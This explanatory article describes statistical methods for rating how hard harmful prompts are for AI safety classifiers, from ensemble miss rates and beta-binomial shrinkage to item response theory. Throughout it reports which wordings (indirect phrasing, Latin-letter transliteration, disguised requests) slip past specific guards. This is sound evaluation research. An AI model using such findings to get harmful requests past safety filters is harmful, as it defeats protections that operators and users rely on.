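# Estimating how hard harmful prompts are for safety classifiers without ground-truth labels

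## What makes a harmful prompt hard for a safety classifier?

A safety classifier is a model that reads a prompt, a response or both and labels the text safe or unsafe. Companies that run chatbots use these classifiers, also called guard models or guards, as filters. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* describes a setup in which an input guard checks the user's prompt before it reaches the chatbot, and an output guard checks the answer before it reaches the user. Widely used guards include Meta's Llama Guard, the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard.

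Some harmful prompts are caught by every safety classifier researchers try, while others get past nearly all of them. No dataset records how hard each prompt is to detect, so researchers have to define difficulty first and then infer it from the classifiers' outputs.

A safety classifier could easily flag a harmful request in plain wording but pass the same request in indirect wording. In a fairly mild, invented example, the plain version is "How do I read my flatmate's private messages without her noticing?" The indirect version is "My flatmate is always on her phone. How might someone keep up with her chats without making a thing of it?" A person who sees them side by side will spot at once that both are requests for the same help.

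### Scores, thresholds and misses

A guard usually bases its verdict on a score, often the probability it assigns to "unsafe" as its next word. The operator picks a threshold, and any prompt that scores above it counts as unsafe. A miss, or false negative, is a safe verdict on a harmful prompt, and a false alarm, or false positive, is an unsafe verdict on a harmless one. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guards that check reasoning models, defines the false-negative rate as the share of unsafe content that a guard classifies as safe, and the false-positive rate as the share of safe content that it classifies as unsafe. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

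So whether a guard misses a given prompt depends partly on a setting that somebody chose. Most operators leave the threshold at 0.5, but *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark in Southeast Asian languages, found that two fine-tuned guards did best near 0.1. The treatment of borderline verdicts can matter even more. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, ran 14 guards on 79,331 texts and measured recall, the share of harmful texts that each guard caught. One of them, Qwen Guard, can answer "controversial" as well as safe or unsafe. When the researchers counted "controversial" as safe, its recall was 46.75%, tenth of the 14. When they counted it as unsafe, recall rose to 83.97% and the guard came first, with no change to the model at all. (Its precision, the share of its alarms that were right, fell from 89% to 69%.)

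Comparing guards at their default settings confuses how well a guard separates harmful prompts from harmless ones with how readily its makers set it to flag prompts. The usual remedy is to compare guards at the same false-positive rate. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 benign prompts from WildChat, a log of real conversations with ChatGPT. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) supports comparison at a stated low rate because averages over all thresholds can hide poor performance where false alarms are a serious problem. On benign prompts from a second chat log, Karne's thresholds produced false alarms at two to almost four times the intended rate, so a 1% false-positive rate means little without a description of the benign prompts used to measure it.

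### Difficulty as a probability

Take a population of classifiers, meaning a list of possible classifiers with a weight for each, and set every threshold to the same false-positive rate α on the same benign prompts. The difficulty of a harmful prompt *x* is then

*d*(*x*) = the probability that a classifier drawn from the population calls *x* safe.

Difficulty runs from 0, when every classifier catches the prompt, to 1, when they all miss it. Some classifiers give different verdicts on the same prompt from one run to the next, so the probability of a miss is an average over runs as well as classifiers. In Karne's tests, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard changed its verdict between runs on 17 to 25% of the requests.

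Eckhardt and Lee (1985) analysed software systems that run several versions of one program in the hope that the versions will not all fail together. The central quantity, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* restates it, is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input. "Difficulty" refers to how this probability varies between inputs. Instance hardness is a similar concept in machine learning. In *An Empirical Study of Instance Hardness*, Smith, Martinez and Giraud-Carrier classified over 190,000 instances with nine learning algorithms and found that all nine got the same 5% wrong. *Data Complexity* (2023) expresses hardness as a weighted sum over a set of algorithms so that it does not depend on any single one.

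Researchers can't test every classifier, so they collect verdicts from a set of them, called a panel, and treat it as a sample of the whole population. They often run the panel on a red-team set, a collection of prompts that people or models wrote to expose failures.

Karne's results show how much rides on who is in the population. He compared 647 harmful requests, each in an indirect, a direct and a blunt wording. These are the shares that four guards missed at the 1% false-positive rate:

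| Guard | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 85% | 23% | 6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 60% | 11% | 1% |
| WildGuard | 46% | 12% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 41% | 26% | 24% |
| Mean of the four | 58% | 18% | 8% |

If the population is these four guards, weighted equally, the bottom row is the average difficulty of the requests in each wording. Indirect wording raises average difficulty by 50 points over blunt wording. The increase would be 79 points if the population were only Llama Guard 3, and 17 if it were only gpt-oss-safeguard. The guards can't be ranked by a single measure of strength, because gpt-oss-safeguard is the best of the four on indirect requests and the worst on blunt ones.

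How hard an individual prompt is also depends on which guards are tested. Harsh and colleagues used 154 requests from StrongREJECT, a public set of forbidden prompts. Four of their five leading guards caught every one, but Qwen Guard, the overall leader, caught only 54.55% and missed 70. Those 70 prompts are very hard for a population of Qwen Guard and its descendants, but trivial for the other four guards.

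Changing the allowed false-positive rate, α, also changes difficulty, by different amounts for different guards. Karne studied 344 requests that a chatbot refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. WildGuard let 298 of them through at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but only 39 at 10%. For Llama Guard 3, the same change reduced the number from 338 to 272.

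How hard a prompt appears also depends on the policy, the written or implied rule about what counts as harmful. Artificial Analysis published the instructions it used for each guard, and they differ a good deal. A guard from NVIDIA works from 23 categories that include profanity, copyright and "unauthorized advice". The policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for gpt-oss-safeguard lists nine kinds of violation, leaves out all three of those, and exempts sensitive topics that come up in education, news or fiction. An otherwise innocent message full of swearing therefore breaks the first policy but not the second. If gpt-oss-safeguard passes it, that verdict is correct under its own policy, and counting it as a miss would make the message look hard only because the guards follow different policies. Harsh and colleagues include an extreme case, a hate-speech detector that caught under 4% of violent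 content.

How hard a prompt is to classify depends on the policy the classifier enforces. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) uses a written constitution to define what counts as harmful, and its training data include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in topic, vocabulary or form and differ only in intent. Under a different constitution, some of those prompts would count as harmful. A difficulty rating therefore makes sense only for classifiers that enforce roughly the same policy, or for prompts on which their policies agree.

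### What difficulty is not

Severity is how bad the harm would be if someone fulfilled the request. It is tempting to assume that the worst requests are the easiest to catch. But Karne's three wordings ask for the same thing, so severity stays put while the average miss rate goes from 8% to 58%. Across categories there is no tidy order either. The 14 guards that Harsh and colleagues tested caught on average 78% of content on suicide and self-harm and 71% of violent content, against 51% of profanity and 43% of threats. Threats are hardly a milder matter than swearing. (Some of the missed profanity will again be a difference of policy.)

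A prompt is ambiguous when people disagree about whether it is harmful. Guards have trouble with such prompts, but the label may be wrong. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that one guard's apparent misses include "wipe out the competition", an ordinary business phrase, and fragments such as "Are you doing well today?", which annotators had marked unsafe because of a surrounding conversation that the guard never received. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate all 315 prompts in a set that its makers describe as wholly adversarial, and the model rated 45 of them benign or mostly harmless. The model's ratings may be wrong, but one prompt in the set, which asks how to stop criminals from using one's credit card details, seems clearly harmless.

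A prompt can be hard for a classifier without being ambiguous to people. Two people looked at 100 of Karne's requests in all three wordings and judged that the versions asked for the same thing in 97% and 100% of cases. But the guards' results differed greatly between versions, as the table shows. The annotators did see the three versions together, and someone who saw only the indirect one would have less information about what it was asking for. If a writer softens the flatmate question far enough, people will eventually start to disagree about what it asks for, and it will become ambiguous as well as hard.

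Textual complexity (length, rare words, nested scenarios) can be measured without running a classifier, and it can make a prompt harder to classify. GLiGuard's developers suspect that long fictional narratives dilute the signs of harm. But GLiGuard also missed those five-word fragments, and in Karne's data the guards missed fewer of the blunt versions than the direct ones on average, even though the blunt versions were longer (a median of 32 tokens against 20).

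A prompt's difficulty for a safety classifier is different from the chance that a chatbot complies with it. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guards against jailbreaks, distinguishes the pass-guardrail rate, which is the share of malicious attempts that the guard lets through, from the attack success rate, which counts only attempts that get past the guard and also draw a harmful response from the chatbot. A prompt that every guard misses can still have an attack success rate of zero if the chatbot refuses it. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that a prompt's harm label is a weak guide to whether the response is harmful.

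Whether a chatbot refuses a prompt is somewhat related to how hard the prompt is for a safety classifier, which is why people confuse the two. When requests were worded indirectly, Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of those that Karne's chatbot refused and only 4% of those it answered. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the figures were 63% and 55%. A chatbot's refusals therefore carry some information about how hard a prompt is for Llama Guard 3, but very little for gpt-oss-safeguard.

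### Two kinds of missing ground truth

"Without ground truth" can mean that a researcher knows every prompt in the set is harmful but has no difficulty ratings. It can also mean that she has unsorted prompts, such as a week of user traffic, and doesn't know which are harmful.

When the prompts are known to be harmful, every "safe" verdict is a miss, so an evaluator can estimate *d*(*x*) as the share of classifiers in the panel that miss the prompt. She can also use item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimates the strength of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. These models usually need an answer key, which here is "unsafe" for every prompt.

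Without ground-truth labels, the classifiers' verdicts alone don't determine how difficult a prompt is. Suppose three out of ten classifiers flag a prompt. If it is harmful, seven classifiers missed it and its estimated difficulty is 0.7. If it is harmless, three classifiers raised a false alarm and difficulty in this sense does not apply. A researcher can still measure how much the classifiers disagree, but estimating difficulty from that disagreement requires extra assumptions, such as those of latent-class models, which treat harmfulness as an unknown and estimate it from patterns in the verdicts across many prompts.

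The two situations are less distinct in practice, because "known to be harmful" covers labels of very different quality. Harsh and colleagues pooled four sources. Two consist entirely of requests written to be harmful, and human annotators labelled the third. An automatic toxicity scorer rated the fourth, and texts scoring above 0.5 counted as unsafe. That scorer, itself a classifier with a threshold, supplied nearly three quarters of the benchmark's unsafe labels. With a threshold of 0.3, 90.6% of the benchmark would have been unsafe, compared with 24.5% at a threshold of 0.7.

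### Why people cannot simply supply the ratings

Experts labelled each prompt in the DIA dataset as easy, medium or hard. *Harnessing Chain-of-Thought Metadata for Task Routing and Adversarial Prompt Detection* (2025) uses these labels but acknowledges that difficulty is a qualitative construct and that its ground truth is not strongly defined. An expert who labels a prompt "hard" might mean that it is hard to answer, hard to judge or hard for some imagined filter.

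People are good at judging what a request is after, but a guard's verdict can depend on features they pay little attention to. Karne asked his two annotators to rank the three versions of each request by how openly they stated the harm. They usually picked out the indirect version, but they reproduced the full order in only 38% and 33% of cases, where guessing would give 17%. Most of their errors came from ranking the direct version above the blunt one. Llama Guard 3 caught 77% of the direct versions and 94% of the blunt ones, even though the annotators could not reliably rank the two.

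Karne also changed a guard's verdicts without changing the text. Qwen3Guard originally flagged 26% of the indirect requests that the chatbot had answered. When Karne shifted the guard's internal activations by the average difference between a request's indirect and blunt versions, it flagged all of them. A shift computed from harmless requests alone made it flag 96%. This is one intervention on one guard, and Karne does not treat it as proof of the mechanism. Still, the text stayed the same, so an annotator reading it could not have predicted the change in verdicts. Difficulty ratings therefore have to come from the classifiers, though annotators can supply the harm labels.

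## How is difficulty calculated from the misses of several classifiers?

The simplest way to get a rating out of a panel is to count its misses. An evaluator runs every classifier on a prompt she knows to be harmful and works out what share of them call it safe. With K classifiers, the ensemble miss rate of prompt *i* is

*d*ᵢ = (1/K) Σₖ 1[classifier *k* calls prompt *i* safe]

The bracket equals 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, so the sum is the number of misses. The result estimates the prompt's difficulty, *d*(*x*).

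Here is an invented panel of five classifiers, A to E, with four harmful prompts. A 1 marks a miss.

| Prompt | A | B | C | D | E | Misses | *d*ᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.6 |

Prompts 3 and 4 both have a difficulty rating of 0.6, although E is the only classifier that misses both. The formula gives every miss the same weight regardless of which classifier made it, even though E misses three of the four prompts and A misses only one.

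### Uncertainty in a small panel

Five classifiers allow only six ratings, so a set of 1,000 prompts will be full of ties. The ratings are also very uncertain. If the five classifiers are a random sample from the population, the Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for a prompt's true difficulty:

(*p* + *z*²/2K ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/K + *z*²/4K²)) / (1 + *z*²/K)

Here *p* is the observed miss rate, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Three misses out of five give an interval of about 0.23 to 0.88. The more familiar formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/K), would give 0.17 to 1.03, and a probability can't exceed 1. It would also give an interval of zero width for a prompt that all five classifiers catch. An evaluator would need about 93 classifiers to measure a difficulty near 0.5 to within ±0.1, and Harsh and colleagues' benchmark had 14.

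Comparing two prompts is no easier. The gap is largest when all five classifiers miss one prompt and catch the other. A sign test takes the classifiers whose verdicts differ between the two prompts and computes how often chance alone would make them all differ in the same direction. For five classifiers, that is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25% of the time, so a panel of five can never show that one prompt is harder than another by the usual 5% standard. A panel of six can, but only if all six miss one prompt and catch the other.

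All of this assumes that the classifiers are independent draws. Guards that share a parent model or training data provide less information than the same number of independent ones. But for an evaluator who cares only about these five guards at these settings, the difficulty is 0.6, with no sampling error.

An evaluator can steady the ratings by borrowing information from the rest of the set. If most of the prompts are easy, one with three misses out of five is probably somewhat easier than 0.6. The beta-binomial model makes this precise. It assumes that true difficulties follow a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, whose mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and that each classifier then misses the prompt with that probability. After *m* misses out of K, the estimated difficulty is

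(*a* + *m*) / (*a* + *b* + K)

This amounts to adding *a* imaginary misses and *b* imaginary catches to the real ones, which pulls (or "shrinks") every rating towards the average. The evaluator can estimate *a* and *b* from the miss counts of all the prompts. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, for an average difficulty of 0.25, the six possible ratings become:

| Misses out of 5 | Miss rate | 95% Wilson interval | Shrunk estimate |
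|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.43 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 to 0.62 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.12 to 0.77 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.23 to 0.88 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.38 to 0.96 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.57 to 1 | 0.67 |

Shrinkage can change the order of the prompts only when some have fewer verdicts than others, for example because a guard returned output that couldn't be parsed. A prompt missed by two out of two guards has a raw miss rate of 1, and a prompt missed by eight out of ten has a raw rate of 0.8. Shrinkage changes these rates to 0.50 and 0.64, so the prompt with more verdicts now ranks as harder.

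### ExpGuard's three tiers

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *EXPGUARD*, used this kind of count to rate the difficulty of a whole dataset. Their prompts cover finance, medicine and law, where jargon can hide a harmful request. One is a request for ways to obscure "haircuts", which in finance are reductions to an asset's value that allow for risk. The panel was Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, and the Defensive and Permissive variants of Aegis-Guard. An item is easy if all four guards classify it correctly, medium if one or two fail, and hard if three or four fail.

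| Items | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | 1,399 (61.49%) | 549 (24.13%) | 327 (14.37%) | 2,275 |
| Training prompts | 34,786 (61.40%) | 17,566 (31.01%) | 4,301 (7.59%) | 56,653 |
| Test responses | 642 (54.04%) | 372 (31.32%) | 174 (14.65%) | 1,188 |
| Training responses | 18,943 (70.41%) | 6,029 (22.41%) | 1,931 (7.18%) | 26,903 |

These tiers differ slightly from ensemble miss rates because Choi and colleagues counted all errors against known harm labels, including false alarms. A harmless question that three guards flag goes in the same hard tier as a harmful request that three guards pass. About 47% of the full dataset is harmless, so the 327 hard test prompts could include both kinds of error, and the published counts don't separate them.

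The counts also depend on the labels being right. Three language models voted on each item's category, and experts checked the votes only for finance. One published example is a question about how to apply Durkan's test, a wrist examination for carpal tunnel syndrome. Two of the three models put it under "unqualified professional advice", a harmful category. Under that label, a guard that allowed the question would be counted as wrong.

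Hard prompts make up 14.37% of the test set and 7.59% of the training set. Choi and colleagues present this as a sign of a rigorous test, but the test set is all finance, medicine and law, while about 65% of the training samples come from general conversations and older safety datasets. More than 21,000 of those samples came from Aegis 2.0, the successor to Aegis-Guard's training dataset, so half the panel may have been trained on similar prompts.

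The hard tier combines prompts that three guards got wrong with those that all four did, so the table doesn't show how many fooled all four. A beta-binomial model gives a rough estimate. With *a* = 0.23 and *b* = 0.87, it predicts 1,400 easy, 547 medium and 328 hard test prompts, almost exactly the real counts, and it predicts that all four guards get about 158 of the hard ones wrong. The close match isn't evidence for the model, because two parameters can nearly always reproduce three shares that add up to 100%. Still, the fitted values imply very little shrinkage. The prior has the weight of only 1.1 extra verdicts, so a prompt that all four guards get wrong would have an estimated failure rate of 0.83.

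Jailbreak techniques, which disguise a request to get it past safety measures, can make a prompt easier for this panel. Choi and colleagues suggest that these techniques could produce harder items, but in their own tests Llama Guard 3 and Aegis-Guard, which supply three of the panel's four members, sometimes flagged more prompts after a jailbreak than before. The researchers suspect that these guards did not understand the original request and were reacting to the odd form of the attack.

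### Thresholds

An evaluator can run each classifier at its vendor's default threshold or choose thresholds that give them all the same false-positive rate. Suppose the five invented classifiers give prompt 3 the scores below, and the default threshold is 0.5 for all of them. The last two columns use the threshold at which each classifier flags 1% of the same benign prompts.

| Classifier | Score | Verdict at 0.5 | Threshold for 1% false positives | Verdict |
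|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | unsafe | 0.70 | safe |
| B | 0.90 | unsafe | 0.55 | unsafe |
| C | 0.41 | safe | 0.30 | unsafe |
| D | 0.35 | safe | 0.30 | unsafe |
| E | 0.08 | safe | 0.05 | unsafe |

The same scores give a miss rate of 0.6 at the default thresholds and 0.2 at thresholds that give every guard the same false-positive rate. The default thresholds are better for measuring how many guards as shipped would let the prompt through, while the matched ones are better for measuring how hard the prompt is to tell apart from harmless text.

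Matching isn't always possible, because some guards return only a verdict. Aegis-Guard's two variants show how leaving guards unmatched can affect difficulty. Both derive from Llama Guard and were trained on the same dataset, but the Defensive variant treats borderline "needs caution" content as unsafe and the Permissive variant treats it as safe. When they disagree about a prompt, one must be wrong whichever label is correct, so the prompt can never be easy in ExpGuard's scheme, even if the two guards differ only in how they treat borderline content.

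Classifiers with graded verdicts also need a cut-off for what counts as a miss. In *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) had six general-purpose language models grade Bangla prompts as safe, offensive, harmful or severe. On average, the models called 47.0% of the unsafe prompts safe. They graded 70.9% of the unsafe prompts lower than the label, but this figure includes severe prompts that a model called harmful. A filter that blocks everything graded "harmful" or above would still stop those, so counting every wrong grade as a miss would overstate how hard the prompts are to catch.

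### Verdicts or scores

Averaging the guards' scores avoids the six-value limit of counting misses. Prompt 3's five scores have a mean of 0.472, so its difficulty on this scale is 1 − 0.472 = 0.528. However, a score of 0.4 from one guard may mean something quite different from 0.4 from another. An evaluator can put the scores on a common scale by finding, for each guard, the share of benign prompts that score at least as high as the harmful one. That share is the false-positive rate the guard's operator would have to accept to catch the prompt. Averaging this rate over the panel gives a finer rating than a count of misses, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's choice of threshold, though it does depend on which benign prompts are used.

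*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) selects prompts by the scores of just one very simple classifier, a logistic regression on weighted word frequencies. The researchers started with 161,430 adversarial prompts with harmful labels. In each round they kept the half that the classifier separated least well from adversarial but harmless prompts, always scoring prompts it had not trained on. After removing near-duplicates and requests that could not feasibly be carried out, they had 13,527. As intended, these prompts are hard for a classifier that uses only vocabulary, but they may not be hard for a guard that takes account of word order and context.

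### Weights and membership of the panel

Weighting classifiers equally is also a choice. If C and D in the invented panel are two versions of the same guard, the evaluator might give them half a vote each, making four votes in total. The failure rate of prompt 3, which C, D and E miss, would then drop from 0.6 to 0.5, while that of prompt 4, which A, B and E miss, would rise from 0.6 to 0.75. Giving half a vote to each of the two Aegis variants in ExpGuard's panel would lower the failure rate of a prompt that only they miss from 0.5 to 0.33.

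A researcher could also weight classifiers by their accuracy or by how many people use them. Usage weights make sense for estimating how often a prompt would get through in practice. Accuracy weights are harder to justify in a plain average, because they change the population being studied to one with more strong classifiers.

The choice of classifiers usually affects the difficulty scores more than the weights do. Detoxify, an older toxicity classifier, had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.5% on ExpGuard's test prompts, so it must have missed nearly all the harmful ones. If Choi and colleagues had added it to the panel, the easy tier would have lost nearly all its harmful prompts.

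The panel can even decide which of two wordings is harder. Kabir and colleagues prepared each Bangla prompt in Bangla script, in Latin letters, and in Bangla mixed with words from another language. They also ran three dedicated guards, which missed these shares of the unsafe prompts:

| Guard | Bangla script | Mixed with another language | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |
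| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |
| Mean of the three | 40.1% | 42.5% | 58.4% |

Writing the prompts in Latin letters makes them much harder for PolyGuard and IndicGuard but slightly easier for Llama Guard 3. Software produced the Latin-letter and mixed versions, and nobody checked them by hand. The researchers' own classifier missed at most 1% of the prompts in any form. It was trained on other prompts from the same six sources, so adding it to the panel would make the test prompts look easier than they are for guards not trained on those sources.

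The miss rate can change more for individual prompts. All six language models flagged a request for help with disposing of a corpse when it was in Bangla script, but five called the mixed version safe. The prompt's miss rate therefore rose from 0 to 0.83 (Wilson intervals of 0 to 0.39 and 0.44 to 0.97). Kabir and colleagues chose this prompt as an illustration, so the increase is probably larger than usual.

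### One guard, sampled four times

Because running a panel of classifiers is inconvenient, some researchers run one guard several times instead. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) did this with a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The reasoning varies between runs, so the verdict can too. They generated four answers for each prompt in the training part of WildGuardMix, a large safety dataset, and counted how many matched the label. All four matched for 85% of the samples. They called a sample difficult if two or three answers were correct.

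Sreedhar and colleagues don't count a sample as difficult if the guard got it right only once or never. They wanted to separate difficult samples from mislabeled ones, and a guard that is consistently "wrong" may be disagreeing with a mistaken label. ExpGuard would put samples with three or four failures in its hardest tier, so Sreedhar and colleagues' difficult samples correspond to its medium tier.

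They then added extra copies of the difficult samples to the training data and trained the guard a second time. They report a gain of 0.5%. The average F1 score on standard safety benchmarks was 0.848, compared with 0.841 for the guard trained once on the full dataset, but the average on custom safety policies fell from 0.878 to 0.875. The main results don't include a guard trained a second time on randomly chosen samples, so some of the small gain may come from the extra training rather than the choice of samples. Reinforcement learning on the difficult samples improved some benchmarks but lowered the overall score.

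Running one guard four times gives as coarse a score as running four guards once each. If a guard classifies a prompt correctly 90% of the time, it will get only two or three runs right in about a third of four-run tests, and the prompt will count as difficult. More runs would fix that, but the result would still not measure difficulty for classifiers in general.

To see why, write *q*ₖ(*x*) for the chance that classifier *k* calls harmful prompt *x* safe on a single run. Repeated runs of one guard estimate *q*ₖ(*x*) for that guard. Difficulty, *d*(*x*), is the average of *q*ₖ(*x*) over the population. If an evaluator draws K guards at random and runs each one R times, the variance of her estimate is

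(variance between guards)/K + (variance between runs)/(KR)

Extra runs shrink only the second term. With a single guard, the first term stays at its full size however large R becomes.

A guard can also be consistently wrong. If Qwen Guard missed the same 70 StrongREJECT prompts on every run, repeated sampling would give each prompt a miss rate of 1, even though the other four leading guards caught them all. Or one guard may flag a prompt on only some runs while all the others flag it every time.

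The share of verdicts that change between runs also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model departs from its most likely next word. Sreedhar and colleagues evaluated their guards at a temperature of 0.6. Near zero, a guard would give almost the same answer every time, and hardly any prompt would count as difficult. Repeated sampling is still useful within a panel because it can give a graded score for a reasoning guard that otherwise returns only a verdict.

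### Averages over a whole set of prompts

Many evaluations report the share of a set of prompts that each classifier misses, without rating individual prompts. In the invented table, this means averaging each column instead of each row. Classifiers A to D each miss 25% of the four prompts, and E misses 75%. The mean of the column averages is 35%, the same as the mean of the row averages.

*NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses such averages to compare datasets. NodeSyn generates test queries from a three-level tree of topics and adds details, such as countries and affected groups, from published sources. The researchers compared these queries with human-written ones and with "generic" ones that a language model wrote without the tree. They ran all three sets through three unnamed guards and measured the bypass rate, the share of queries that a guard classified as safe.

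| Subject | Guard | Human-written | Generic synthetic | NodeSyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | A | 67.10% | 1.70% | 78.81% |
| Medical advice | B | 60.27% | 68.40% | 81.41% |
| Medical advice | C | 32.19% | 29.20% | 50.19% |
| Self-harm | A | 29.61% | 35.63% | 72.95% |
| Self-harm | B | 13.69% | 11.25% | 56.35% |
| Self-harm | C | 40.33% | 2.00% | 47.13% |

NodeSyn has the highest bypass rate in every row, but the order of the other two sets depends on the guard. On medical advice, guard A flagged almost all the generic queries and guard B passed more than two thirds of them, so the three-guard average bypass rate of 33% describes neither guard well. The thresholds also differed. Guard C flagged a query only when its probability of being harmful exceeded 0.6 under a policy the researchers supplied, while A and B ran without a custom policy.

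Rashid and colleagues suggest that guards recognise explicit content and miss subtler queries. That may be right, but a bypass rate measures difficulty only if the guards should have flagged every query. The researchers say the guards have no category for medical advice, which is why a separate test of chatbot responses excluded it. A guard may therefore be correct, under its own policy, to pass a medical question.

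Some of the self-harm queries may also be harmless. The instructions for generating NodeSyn queries asked for prompts that reflect the concerns of particular groups, including researchers and healthcare professionals. All the queries about previous self-harm episodes involved healthcare professionals, and a guard may be right to pass a clinician's question about a patient's history. The instructions for the generic self-harm set, by contrast, asked for queries that would test a safety filter. Human reviewers confirmed that nearly all the self-harm queries were on topic, but an on-topic query can be harmless. Some of the gap between the sets could come from harmless queries, and the bypass rates can't show how much.

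Even with perfect labels, an average miss rate doesn't show whether classifiers miss the same prompts. If three classifiers each miss half of a set, the average is 50% whether they all miss the same half or no prompt gets past all three. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) measures this overlap by counting the harmful requests in persuasive wording that a chatbot answered and that Llama Guard 3 and both versions of a second monitor, Latent Guard, all let through. The counts for three different chatbots were 366, 411 and 568.

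An evaluator can also rate small groups of similar prompts instead of single prompts or whole sets. *REINS* (2026) includes GUISE, a dataset of 900 disguised harmful requests with 20 for each scenario, and measures how often nine models gave harmful responses in each scenario. Requests about crime succeeded most often, at 82.3% on average. This figure is closer to an attack success rate than to a miss rate because the models were answering the requests, not classifying them, but the same grouping would work for a panel of guards. Twenty prompts give a steadier average than one, provided they are similar in difficulty.

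Researchers can compute all of these ratings from the individual verdicts, but not from a published average. Kabir and colleagues released all their models' outputs, so other researchers can calculate a miss rate for each Bangla prompt in each of its three forms.

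## What does item response theory add to a miss rate?

An ensemble miss rate gives a miss by the panel's best classifier the same weight as a miss by its worst. Item response theory (IRT) can weight them differently because it also estimates how strong each classifier is. Here the classifiers are the test-takers and the harmful prompts are the questions, or "items".

### The Rasch model

The simplest version, the Rasch model, has one number for each classifier and one for each prompt:

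P(classifier *k* flags prompt *i*) = σ(θₖ − bᵢ)

Here θₖ is the classifier's ability and bᵢ is the prompt's difficulty. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts θₖ − bᵢ into the probability that the classifier flags the prompt. Since σ(0) = 0.5, a prompt's difficulty is the ability at which a classifier has an even chance of flagging it. A classifier with an ability of 1 flags a prompt of difficulty 0 with probability σ(1) = 0.73, and a prompt of difficulty 2 with probability σ(−1) = 0.27.

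The difficulty parameter *b* can be any number, while the difficulty *d*(*x*) runs from 0 to 1, but the two are closely related. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, interpret a question's difficulty as the share of the test-taker population that would fail it. If abilities follow a standard normal distribution, *b* = 0 corresponds to *d*(*x*) = 0.5 and *b* = 1 to about 0.70.

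Take an invented panel of four classifiers with abilities of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The best-fitting (maximum-likelihood) difficulty for a prompt is the value of bᵢ that solves

Σₖ σ(θₖ − bᵢ) = the number of classifiers that flag prompt *i*

The left side is the number of catches that the model predicts, and it falls as bᵢ rises. If every classifier has seen every prompt, the left side is the same function for all of them. Prompts with equal numbers of catches therefore get the same difficulty, and fewer catches always mean a higher one:

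| Misses out of 4 | Miss rate | Rasch difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −∞ |
| 1 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 1 | ∞ |

When every classifier has judged every prompt, the Rasch model ranks the prompts exactly as the miss rate does, including ties, even if it estimates the classifiers' abilities at the same time. It also ranks test-takers in the same order as their average scores, as Truong and colleagues found for language models on Civil Comments, a toxicity-detection dataset.

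Lalor, Wu and Yu (2019), in *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns*, report that their Rasch difficulties were very similar but not identical to the percentage of models that got each item right. They attribute the difference to which items each model got right. That can't change the order of the items when a Rasch model is fitted exactly to complete data, so missing data or their approximate fitting method seem likelier causes.

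### Classifiers that saw different prompts

Miss rates are not comparable when different prompts go to different classifiers. This can happen when an evaluator pools verdicts from two published benchmarks or runs an expensive classifier on only some of her prompts.

Suppose the two weaker classifiers in the invented panel are tested on one prompt and the two stronger ones on another, and one classifier in each pair misses. Both prompts have a miss rate of 0.5, but their Rasch difficulties are −1 and 1, and the model predicts that the full panel would miss them at rates of 0.31 and 0.69. To estimate these difficulties, the evaluator must put all four abilities on one scale, using other prompts given to both pairs. Without shared prompts, she couldn't tell whether the second pair was stronger or had received easier prompts.

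Truong and colleagues tested this kind of transfer by scoring a language model on 50 questions and predicting its answers to 50 others. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a question the model got right had a higher predicted probability of a correct answer than one it got wrong. The Rasch model had an AUC of 0.78, against 0.5 for the average score. The average score is a weak baseline, because it predicts the same probability for every question and so can't rank one model's questions. Still, the AUC of 0.78 shows that difficulties estimated from other models carry over to a new one.

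The same property lets an evaluator rate new classifiers. Once she has fixed the prompts' difficulties, a classifier that flags six out of ten has an estimated ability of 0.41 if the prompts all have difficulty 0, and 2.41 if they all have difficulty 2. A textbook chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, recommends building a bank of red-team prompts with known parameters, so that evaluators can score each new model without repeating the calibration.

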